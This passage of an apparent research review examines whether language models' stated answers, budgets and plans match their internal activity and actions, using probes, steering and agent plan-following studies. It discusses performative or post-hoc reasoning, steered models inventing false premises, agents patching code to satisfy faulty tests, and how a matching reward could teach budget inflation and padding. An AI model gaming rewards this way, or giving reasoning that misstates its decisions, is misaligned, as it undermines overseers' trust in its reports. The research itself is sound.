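Similar reasoning can even end in opposite answers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of responses in which a model reversed its answer to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning in these pairs was 96 per cent as similar as in pairs whose answers agreed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer. However, a general measure of similarity could miss a change in one decisive sentence.

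### Models that stand by their own first answer

An announcement is the model's own text and stays in view while the model works. Both facts seem to matter, at least when the text is an answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two figures was a city's latitude, then let it answer again, sometimes with advice that supposedly came from another model. They left its first answer visible in half of the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. The model changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of trials when the first answer was visible and in 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. When the first answer was visible and there was no advice, the model never changed it.

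The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model: the rate of change was 33.2 per cent with the answer visible and 31.3 per cent with it hidden. The model was also not simply copying what it saw. When the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one on the trivial task of saying which of two numbers is even, it corrected the mistake about three quarters of the time.

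Other work has found the same tendency more widely. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that a model's earlier answers influenced its later ones in all 22 models tested. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models are up to 26 per cent more confident in their own answer than in an identical answer from a user. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos while new clues arrived one at a time. When a clue ruled out the previous answer, 14 open models still repeated it 29 to 65 per cent of the time, and four frontier models did so 15 to 29 per cent of the time.

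Models' tendency to stick to their own earlier judgements may be weaker in newer models. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) presented models with a moral position and labelled it as their own earlier judgement, a user's or another AI's. Models stuck to the position more when it was labelled "your", but this effect was much smaller in the newer models.

The same label can also make a model more likely to change its answer. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models read an argument against their answer, and telling them that they had written the argument themselves made them change their answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. A model that holds to its own text can still be swayed too easily by opposing advice. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma overreacted to such advice, losing about 2.6 times as much confidence as it should have when its first answer was hidden.

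These experiments tested answers, and a budget or list of steps may not influence a model as strongly. Still, they make it plausible that a model would follow its own announcement to some extent even without being rewarded for it. They also give some support to Wu and colleagues' view that a budget works differently when it appears as a first-person sentence inside the model's reasoning. A bad announcement could do more harm because it comes at the start, since *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that errors in the first step of reasoning can significantly worsen the result.

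### The baseline for a matching reward

Filler is common even in models that were not rewarded for matching an announcement. Without such a reward, between 32 and 57 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning came after the commitment boundary, as did between 77 and 87 per cent of Gemma's. If the figure for gpt-oss-20b were 50 per cent after training with a matching reward, that would not show that the reward had increased filler. A study of matching rewards therefore needs to measure the same model on the same problems before training. It also needs a copy trained for correctness alone, because Gai and colleagues saw early commitment develop under that reward.

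Percentages could mislead even then. If a model learned to solve a problem in half as many tokens but checked as much as before, a larger share of its text would come after the boundary, even though it had added no filler. Counting the tokens on each side of the boundary avoids this problem. Suppose a model with an announced budget of 600 tokens reaches the boundary at token 300. If researchers change the announced number to 1,000 and the boundary stays at 300 while the later text grows from 300 tokens to 700, the extra text looks like padding. If the boundary moves to 600, the model has used at least some of the larger budget to reach its answer, though it may only be taking longer to get there.

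The later text could still include checks that sometimes correct a wrong answer. To find out, the researchers would have to delete that text across many problems and count how many answers change from right to wrong.

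## Experiments that read and alter the model's internal activity

Forcing a model to answer early may produce an answer it would not otherwise have settled on. Researchers can avoid this by reading the model's internal activity while it writes undisturbed. They can often identify the answer from this activity well before it appears in the text, and sometimes before the reasoning begins. This early answer is a commitment the model has not announced, and none of the experiments below rewarded a model for matching such a commitment.

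### How probes and steering work

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, usually thousands long. A probe predicts a fact from such a list. To train one, researchers run the model on many questions, save the list from one layer at one point in the text, and label each list with what the model went on to do. They then test the probe on questions not used in training.

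Suppose the list held only two numbers, which average (3, 1) just before the model calls a search tool and (1, 1) just before it answers without the tool. The simplest probe takes the difference between these averages, (2, 0), and measures how far a new list lies in that direction. For the list (2.8, 1), it would predict a tool call.

Testing on new questions matters because a large probe can memorise its training examples. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) enlarged a probe in stages. Its accuracy rose from 30 to 96 per cent on the training questions but stayed at chance on new ones.

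Even an accurate probe shows only a correlation, since a model's activity can contain information that the model never uses. Steering tests for cause by adding the direction to the activity as the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here *h* is the list of numbers, *v* is the difference between the two averages, and α is the strength of the push. If a push along *v* makes the model call a tool when it otherwise wouldn't, and an equally large push in another direction doesn't, then *v* can influence the decision.

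### Answers that the text has not yet revealed

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level science questions. At each point in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the final answer in three ways: using a probe, forcing an early answer, and having another language model read the text so far and either name the option the reasoning was heading for or reply "N/A".

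A probe that read one token at a time did little better than chance on DeepSeek-R1. A probe that combined the activity from all the text so far averaged 88 per cent on the recall questions, compared with 28 per cent for the same kind of probe trained on random labels.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the reader of the text reached similar accuracy only later. On the hard questions, all three were much less accurate at first and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how much the probe's rate of improvement differed from the reader's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.42 on recall questions and 0.01 on hard ones. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.44 and 0.23, so that model's text lagged behind its internal activity on hard questions too.

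In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order" from four options. Before the reasoning began, the probe predicted the final answer with over 90 per cent confidence. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all the options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

The paper calls such reasoning performative. Part of the gap comes from the measurement, because the researchers told the reader to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. A text that compares four options in turn also gives a reader little basis for a guess, even if the comparison is a sensible precaution.

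Stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high enough cut token use by up to 80 per cent on the recall questions and 30 per cent on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. In the detailed results for DeepSeek-R1, the reductions were 68 and 50 per cent at thresholds that kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy.

At least some of the backtracking was genuine. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. These responses had 0.020 changes of course per step (backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations), compared with 0.045 in the others. The paper's summary describes such changes as occurring "almost exclusively" where belief shifts, but the steadily confident responses still had them at a little under half the rate of the others, which is a weaker result.

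The timing was also inconsistent. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1's written reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's confidence, but on hard questions they did not. In gpt-oss-120b, the written reconsideration seemed to come before the shift. A "wait" in the text is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure during that response, but not that its preferred answer changed at that sentence.

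### Steering the decision to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, examined whether a model would call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. They used a probe to read each model's internal activity just before the first token of reasoning.

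They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen tool case above a randomly chosen no-tool case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The probe became less accurate early in the reasoning, then almost perfect by the end. Its readings from before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80 per cent of the time.

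The researchers then steered each model on 100 new cases in each direction. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped under the strongest steering.

| Model and test | Push against a tool call | Push towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's summary gives the range as 7 to 79 per cent. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

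On When2Call, pushing Qwen3-4B's internal activity towards a tool call flipped 62 per cent of its decisions when it reasoned first, compared with 29 per cent when it did not.

The reasoning often justified the new decision. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, the model normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, its reasoning included the fact that the tool only adjusted volume and the possibility that the user wanted this, and the model set the volume to 100. When another user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model normally ran the search. Under steering, its reasoning questioned whether the city name needed a state after it, and the model then asked the user for more details.

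Two other language models classified these changes and agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, the reasoning relied on invented facts, default values or user intentions. In the other 5, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds. Some invention was to be expected, since a model can hardly argue for a tool that doesn't suit the request without making something up.

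Esakkiraja and colleagues took the direction from activity before the reasoning, but they applied it throughout the model's response. The flips therefore show how constant steering towards one decision affects the text, not that a decision made at the start would persist and shape the text without further steering.

### False premises and conclusions that do not follow

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports a similar experiment on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which follow instructions but had no special training in long reasoning. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logic puzzles, social behaviour and sport.

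Just before the reasoning began, probes could predict the model's final answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most of the tasks. The exception was logic, where the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning also helped most on logic, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65 to 90 per cent. As with DeepSeek-R1, the probes predicted answers best on questions that the model could mostly answer without reasoning.

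Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering by the same amount in random directions. With random steering, the flip rate approached one half at high strength, as would happen if the model were guessing between yes and no.

When steering produced a wrong answer, Cox and colleagues looked for two patterns in the reasoning:

- In *confabulation*, the model invents a false premise that supports the answer. Steered towards calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, one model wrote that he is a basketball player.
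- In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. One model correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

Confabulation closely fits the definition of post-hoc reasoning, because the text changes to support an answer that something else has determined. In non-entailment, the text changes little, and the answer does not follow from it.

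Many responses showed both faults, and some were nonsense. A language model classified a sample of 200, of which 108 combined false premises with a conclusion that did not follow, 47 were confabulation and 40 were non-entailment. When it classified the sample again, it gave the same label 81.5 per cent of the time. Strong steering evidently often damaged the reasoning instead of redirecting it.

The early answers were not final either. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in at most 20 per cent of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers supplied reasoning with a subtle mistake that implied the opposite answer, between 52 and 78 per cent of answers about anachronisms changed, even though the models could answer those questions without reasoning.

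Steering also failed on the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried, gpt-oss-20b. Steering flipped hardly more answers than random steering did, even on questions about anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models' answers depend more on the text. Esakkiraja and colleagues did steer reasoning models, so the task or the particular model may also explain the different results.

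### Walking to the car wash

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reproduced a related failure in the open model Qwen3-8B, after it was first seen in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A user who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Of 210 responses, 194 recommended walking, 10 driving and 6 neither. Reasoning at length before answering made little difference.

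When one instruction required a set format with an "Action" heading, every response recommended walking. Jo suggests that filling in this heading early commits the model to its answer. The evidence for this is thin, because 85 to 100 per cent of responses to other instructions already recommended walking. When the same format was combined with a role and a user profile, the rate was 85 per cent with reasoning switched on.

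Jo also read the model's activity with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. Given activity from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text. It answered "walk" for five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving, so the model may have leaned towards walking and then corrected itself.

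This part of the study is preliminary. It covers one question, one model and one layer, and the oracle's answers depended heavily on how its prompt was worded. On text that already included the recommendation to walk, the oracle identified the answer in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model would give, and in 11 of 16 when asked to choose between walking and driving.

### When a readable answer is only a first guess

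A probe can find an answer that the model later abandons. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3-4B to answer after each sentence of its reasoning. The answer changed in 32 per cent of cases, averaged over several kinds of task. The answer almost never changed when the model had to choose one tool from a list, which fits the strong early readings for tool use. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) places commitment at the point where the model's preference becomes stable, which can be later than when an answer becomes readable.

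A model's internal activity may not contain an early answer when the task needs step-by-step work. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that when a model had to count digits or trace a path, the exact answer became readable only about one step before the end. Early signals on other tasks were coarse, and answers read from them were less accurate than those the model gave when asked to answer directly.

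The probe may also be detecting a fact about the question. If a request comes with no suitable tool, activity that represents this fact would predict a reply without a tool before the model had decided anything. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) illustrates the general problem with a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the later numbers, though the task requires no planning.

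Han and colleagues tested whether probes detect the option the model is about to mention. In puzzles with several candidate answers, they probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong candidate. The probe identified that candidate 97 per cent of the time and the final answer only 22 per cent, against 19 per cent by chance. A probe for the answer performed at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its answer in the conclusion, but was 86 per cent accurate one token before.

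However, this objection does not refute *Reasoning Theater*. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on similar questions with the same kind of probe as Boppana and colleagues, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option. The probe beat its baseline by 40 percentage points even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. The two experiments differed in model, task and probe, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

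### When steering pushes too far

Steering can put a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. In the two-number example, a push with α = 1 moves the no-tool average of (1, 1) to the tool average of (3, 1). A push with α = 12 moves it to (25, 1), far beyond either average. Esakkiraja and colleagues used strengths of up to 12 in most tests and 30 in one. Cox and colleagues used strengths of up to 20, and more of the output became unreadable as the strength rose.

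Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions, including ones based on the difference between averages, move a model's internal activity outside its natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the out-of-range part of the change, but misleading if that part activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, because the intervention can then produce the expected behaviour through that pathway.

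Such abnormal routes may be rare. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) looked for them in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models and found signs of them in at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions. Those models are older and smaller, so the figure may not hold for strong interventions in a reasoning model. Researchers can also check directly whether the altered activity stays close to normal. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the altered activity in Gemma 3 stayed close to the original in direction and within 10 per cent of its size, much like the natural variation between questions. The same check would make the flips in the tool-use experiment easier to interpret.

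A failed intervention is ambiguous too. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that probes could read the carried digits in addition problems, but replacing the model's activity with activity from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts. The model may not use the information that the probe reads, or the intervention may have altered the wrong part of the model's activity.

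### From silent commitments to written ones

The clearest evidence that an endpoint can shape the preceding text comes from cases smaller than a whole chain of thought. Hanna and Ameisen describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet. After a line ending in "grab it", the model's activity already represented "rabbit", and the model then wrote a line about hunger that led up to that word. Altering this representation changed both the rhyme and the words before it.

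Hanna and Ameisen found the same mechanism over a very short distance in Qwen3 models. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got this right, and suppressing its internal representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely. In couplets, even the larger Qwen3 models seldom planned the words leading up to the rhyme.

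Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, could predict features of a coming response from the model's internal activity at the prompt, including the response's length and number of reasoning steps. *LARFT* (2026) reports that activity at the first token predicts the response's final length, and that activity at the last token reflects how much the model has written. Information about the final length could help a model announce an honest budget, and information about how much it has written could help it pad its answer to reach an inflated one.

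A written announcement stays in the model's input, so it may influence later output more than an unwritten commitment does, as the models that followed mistaken reasoning about anachronisms suggest. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that in a task of generating random samples, a model's later output became more predictable from its activity as its own earlier output accumulated. But a written plan can also be inspected and corrected, and a model can ignore it, as DeepSeek-R1 ignored the budgets in its prompt. No one has tested whether rewarding a model for matching its announcement would make the announcement influence the model as constantly as steering does.

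Probes could help test whether a matching reward teaches a model that writes its own budget, such as SelfBudgeter, to inflate that budget and pad its answer to fit. Researchers could train a probe to predict how many tokens the model would use on a problem without a budget, then read it just before the model fills in the budget field. Suppose the probe predicts 600 tokens, but the model announces 1,000 and writes 1,000. If this gap grew during training with a matching reward, but not in a copy trained for correctness alone, the reward would be causing the inflation and padding.

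## Whether agents carry out the plans they declare

An agent can have a written plan in its input for a whole task and still not carry it out. Several groups of researchers have compared plans with records of what agents then did. As far as their papers report, none of these agents had been rewarded for following a plan, so the records show roughly how closely agents follow plans before such a reward is introduced.

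### How often agents complete their own plans in order

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three open models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. Each model wrote a plan, which stayed in its input while it chose one action at a time and read each result. The tasks came from four benchmarks. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Mind2Web and WebArena involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bugs in published software.

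A rule-based program then checked each run. It ignored parts of the plan that required no action and tried to match the remaining steps, in order, to the agent's actions. The agent could take extra actions between steps, but a single missing or misplaced step failed the whole run. The table gives the share of runs that passed.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% | 24% | 12% |
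| ALFWorld | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| WebArena | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The paper's abstract gives a narrower range of 22 to 45 per cent, which leaves out WebArena and Gemma's 12 per cent on SWE-bench. The paper's text gives 66 to 69 per cent for WebArena, which doesn't match its detailed results.

It is also hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.35. The program's agreement was 0.31 with one of them and 0.34 with the other. The program therefore agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other, but that level of agreement is low, so the percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

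Writing a plan made little difference to success. DeepSeek-V4 completed 48 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks with a plan in its input and 44 per cent without one. On SWE-bench, it fixed 36 per cent of the bugs with a plan and 38 per cent without one.

### Why longer plans fail more often

Long plans rarely survived. The next table shows the pass rate by the number of steps in the plan.

| Benchmark and model | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
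|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 36.7% | 21.4% | 0% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 | 49.6% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 | 39.2% | 31.2% | 10.0% |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3.6 | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Mind2Web, Gemma 4 | 24.8% | 13.4% | 12.7% |

Some of this decline would occur even if agents didn't lose track of long plans, because a plan counts as carried out only if every step is. If an agent carries out each step with probability *r*, independently of the others, it completes a plan of *n* steps with probability rⁿ. Qwen3.6 completed 31.5 per cent of Mind2Web plans of four or five steps, which implies an *r* of about 0.77. The same *r* would give 19 per cent for six or seven steps and 10 per cent for eight to ten, close to the actual figures of 17.9 and 8.6. So Qwen3.6 seems to have been about as reliable at each step in long plans as in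 short ones.

That explanation does not account for Gemma's results on ALFWorld. Its rate on short plans implies that it would complete about 36 per cent of plans with six or seven steps in order, but it completed 4.8 per cent. The type of plan may be part of the reason. Gemma completed 49 per cent of its simple step-by-step plans in order, but under 1 per cent of its plans that divided sub-goals into smaller steps. The simple plans averaged 4.3 steps and the others averaged 10. Agents also had at most 24 actions per task, which left few to spare if something went wrong during a long plan.

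A matching reward based on this check would favour short plans. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 completed 73 per cent of its plans that had fewer than four steps, so a model could raise its score considerably by writing shorter plans.

### Scoring a plan that someone else wrote

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs of the programming agent SWE-agent with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral's coding model Devstral-small. The plan came from the developers, and its standard version had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. The other seven settings removed the plan, left out one of two phases, added one of two extras, changed the order of the phases or repeated the plan every five steps.

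Their compliance score combines three fractions:

- *Coverage* is the share of the planned phases that appear at least once.
- *Order* is the share of the planned phases that first appear in the right relative order.
- *Fidelity* is the number of planned phases divided by that number plus the number of unplanned kinds of action that appear.

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one short run, the agent spent three steps finding the code, patched it at the fourth and submitted the patch, which did not fix the bug. It completed two of the four phases, so coverage and order are both 0.5. It did nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1, and compliance is the cube root of 0.25, or 0.63. In another failed run, the agent went through all four phases but tried to reproduce the bug before it had found the relevant code. Three of the four phases were in the right relative order, which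 gives a compliance of 0.91.

The score can also fall when an agent takes a sensible extra step. An agent that completes all four phases in order but also runs the project's existing tests has a fidelity of 4/5, which lowers its compliance to 0.93. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran those tests, a practice Liu and colleagues consider useful.

### Habits from training

Without any plan, Devstral-small mostly found the code, reproduced the bug, patched it and validated the patch. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped reproduction. The two DeepSeek models usually just found the code and patched it. Liu and colleagues attribute these routines to training. A high compliance score for Devstral-small is weak evidence that the plan guided it, because it would have done most of the same things anyway.

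The plan still had some influence. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase than with no plan. The incomplete plan seems to have led them to skip a step they would otherwise have taken. Their success rates also fell, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan does more harm than no plan.

That conclusion is less certain for DeepSeek-R1. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, the model wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in 349 cases, which led to repeated errors and ended many runs early. The change of plan disrupted how the model used the software as well as how it approached the bug. Runs that end early score low on compliance whether or not the model was disregarding its plan.

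Agents sometimes followed habit instead of an explicit instruction. When the plan put patching before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. Adding useful steps to the plan didn't reliably improve results. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs when the plan included running the existing tests at the start and end. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long test output led it to work on the test environment instead of the bug.

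Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates for all four models, which fits the idea that a plan's influence fades as other text accumulates. But compliance with the plan rose clearly only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three. The reminders may have helped mainly by bringing agents back from side tasks, without making them follow the plan's phases more closely.

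Keeping a record of the agent's own commitment can matter even more. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), an agent's software stored what the agent had committed to. Removing only that record made the agent abandon its plan at essentially every step. The agents never succeeded at their tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether sticking to a plan helps.

### When software enforces the plan

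Oota and colleagues also built software that turns a plan into the structure of the run, so the agent can't drift to another step. They made four versions. The first carries out a fixed plan, and the second lets the model revise the rest of the plan after each step. The third breaks the task into sub-goals and passes them to separate workers. The fourth has the model write several competing plans, tries each from a fresh start, and uses a judge model to pick the best result. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld.

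| How the agent used its plan | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in the input only | 48.0% | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| Fixed plan | 55.6% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| Plan revised after each step | 63.3% | 66.2% | 55.0% |
| Sub-goals given to workers | 84.0% | 71.4% | 60.0% |
| Several plans tried | 91.8% | 79.6% | 49.5% |

The paper's main gain on ALFWorld, from 0.48 to 0.92, compares the first and last rows for DeepSeek-V4. These rows differ in much more than enforcement. The agent in the last row made about three attempts at each task instead of one, and a judge chose among them. To measure the effect of the extra attempts, Oota and colleagues ran the agent three times without a plan and had the same judge choose. Success reached 52.6 per cent, or 60.0 per cent if a task counted whenever any of the three attempts succeeded. Extra attempts therefore explain only part of the gain.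 The rest could come from trying deliberately different approaches as well as from sticking to each one.

The fixed-plan row comes closest to testing the effect of making an agent follow its declared plan. DeepSeek-V4 gained 7.6 points, Qwen3.6 gained 1.0 and Gemma gained 36.2. Gemma had scored only 11.2 per cent without a plan, so its gain may have come mostly from leaving a way of working that suited it poorly. On WebArena, a fixed plan lowered DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 47.2 to 37.2 per cent.

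The other headline gain, a rise in success rate from 0.36 to 0.44 on SWE-bench, came from DeepSeek-V4 with sub-goals and workers. In the one set of runs for which the paper reports completion, this version planned nearly 14 units of work per bug, completed about 2 of them, and finished the whole plan in 0.5 per cent of runs. The software controlled the order in which it assigned the work but couldn't make the agent finish it. Since the agent so rarely completed its plan, doing so can hardly explain the higher success rate. This version also made more model calls than the ordinary agent.

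Separating planning from acting is not always better. In *Decoupling Reasoning from Action*, GPT-4o chose tool inputs less accurately when planning and tool use had separate contexts, scoring 7.12 compared with 8.08 when they shared one.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tried a lighter kind of enforcement in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*. Their software, LivePlan, checks each of a programming agent's actions before it runs. If the agent tries to patch code it hasn't located, or to submit a patch it hasn't validated, LivePlan blocks the action and adds advice to the agent's input. After five blocks in a row, it lets the agent proceed. When a pattern could be either wasteful or thorough, such as a long stretch of reading files, LivePlan only adds advice.

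On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, success rose from 21.8 to 34.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, from 13.2 to 28.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 52.5 to 58.0 for MiniMax-M2.5. Besides enforcement, the agents again received advice about the particular bug from a stronger model. With the same monitor but only stock messages, the gains were 3.2, 5.8 and 1.7 percentage points, so most of the improvement depended on the advice.

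### When an agent should leave its plan

Some runs in these studies failed because the agent followed the plan. Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with SAGE, a method in which a stronger model reads a finished run and writes a new plan for a second attempt. One plan required a change to a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and stopped without producing a patch, although it had fixed the same bug earlier without the new plan. Across the whole benchmark, SAGE lowered the success rate by 3.0 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.1 for MiniMax-M2.5, but raised it by 5.0 for Gemini.

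Even a sound plan can make an agent perform worse. With the standard plan in *From Plan to Action*, some agents wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then repeatedly patched the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, they skipped the test and fixed the bug. This was uncommon, and Liu and colleagues warn that the models may have memorized those fixes during training. GPT-5 mini's departures from the plan look more like good judgement, because it tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs and follow the plan on hard ones.

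A household task from Oota and colleagues shows how a strict check can count a sensible change as a failure. The plan had one route in case the tomato was in the fridge and another in case it was on the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then took the tomato from the countertop. Completing every step of both routes would have made no sense. Oota and colleagues acknowledge that plans with alternative routes are not directly comparable with ordered lists.

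Oota and colleagues separately measured how much of each plan the agents completed, scoring them against their latest plan instead of their first. On ALFWorld, agents that could revise their plans after each step completed 100 per cent of their planned units but solved 55 to 66 per cent of the tasks. An agent that can always rewrite the rest of its plan will always appear to have followed it, so this measure penalises neither drift nor sensible revision.

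Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, use two judge models. One checks whether the agent's actions follow its current plan. The other rates the plan itself and, if the agent has replanned, checks whether the new plan addresses the reason for the change. An agent that replans for no reason can pass the first check but should fail the second.

The results come from 59 test runs of a system that plans and searches the web. Of the 281 errors that human experts marked in those runs, 65 involved a failure to follow the plan and only 14 involved a poor plan. The adherence judge caught 89 per cent of the adherence errors, but the experts had marked only 52 per cent of the errors it flagged. Some of the others were real errors that the experts had missed. A judge with that many apparent false alarms could still penalise a lot of good work if it were used as a training reward.

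*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that build video games, and judges separately whether an action follows the plan and whether it serves the task. An action that departs from the plan but still serves the task is probably an adaptation, while one that neither follows the plan nor serves the task is drift. This judgement depends on how well the reviewer understands the task, since an action can look useful without helping. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) avoids that problem by measuring drift against known solutions. In 72 per cent of GPT-5.4's classified failures, the model made useful progress at first, then left every valid path and did not recover. But known solutions exist only for test problems, and an agent can leave a valid path because it is following a bad plan.

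A score could accept a revised plan only if the agent made the revision before acting and could point to something it had learned since the last version. Suppose a plan includes editing a file called parser.py, and the agent finds that the file doesn't exist. If the agent records this and changes the step to name the right file before making the edit, a scorer can check the reason against the error message and confirm that the revision came first. If the agent edits another file and rewrites the plan afterwards, the new plan describes the edit but can't have guided it.

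For similar reasons, Liu and colleagues advise against maximising compliance. They recommend using it as one training signal and to trigger reminders while an agent works, while leaving the agent free to adapt.

### Too little conformity, at least in older and smaller models

In the records from Oota and colleagues and those of the programming agents, the most common fault was that the agent did too little of what it had planned or been told to do. These models can therefore raise a matching score at first by doing more of the planned work, before they need to pad or copy anything. However, the studies looked mainly for missing and misplaced steps. An agent that carried out a pointless step because it was in the plan would have passed the check by Oota and colleagues, so the records could understate how often agents do this.

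The shortfall also varies widely between models. While running on SWE-bench Pro, LivePlan detected attempts to skip a phase of the plan in 81 per cent of runs with DeepSeek-V3, 44 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2 per cent with MiniMax-M2.5.

The newest agents seem to stay close to plans they write themselves. Bai and colleagues had several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model Kimi K3, build browser games from an empty folder. The agents first wrote a plan covering the game's rules, controls and 3D models, then typically worked for hours and made around a thousand model calls. A language model checked a sample of actions from each quarter of the run against the plan. In the last quarter of the largest projects, 91 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's sampled actions followed its plan, as did 99 per cent of Kimi K3's and all of GPT-6 Astra's. Nearly all the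 unplanned work still served the game, and it typically came from additions that someone had approved after the agent wrote the plan.

These figures are not comparable with the pass rates from Oota and colleagues. Suppose an agent plans five steps, spends 100 actions on the first three and stops. Every action follows the plan, so the agent scores 100 per cent on the measure used for the games, but it fails a check that requires all five steps. This may have happened in the games, since even the best agent met under two thirds of the functional requirements. The agents also had packages of instructions for planning, building and testing, which may have helped them follow their plans. Running the stricter check on the same logs would show whether the newest agents finish their plans or follow them only partway.

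## How accurately models predict their own behaviour

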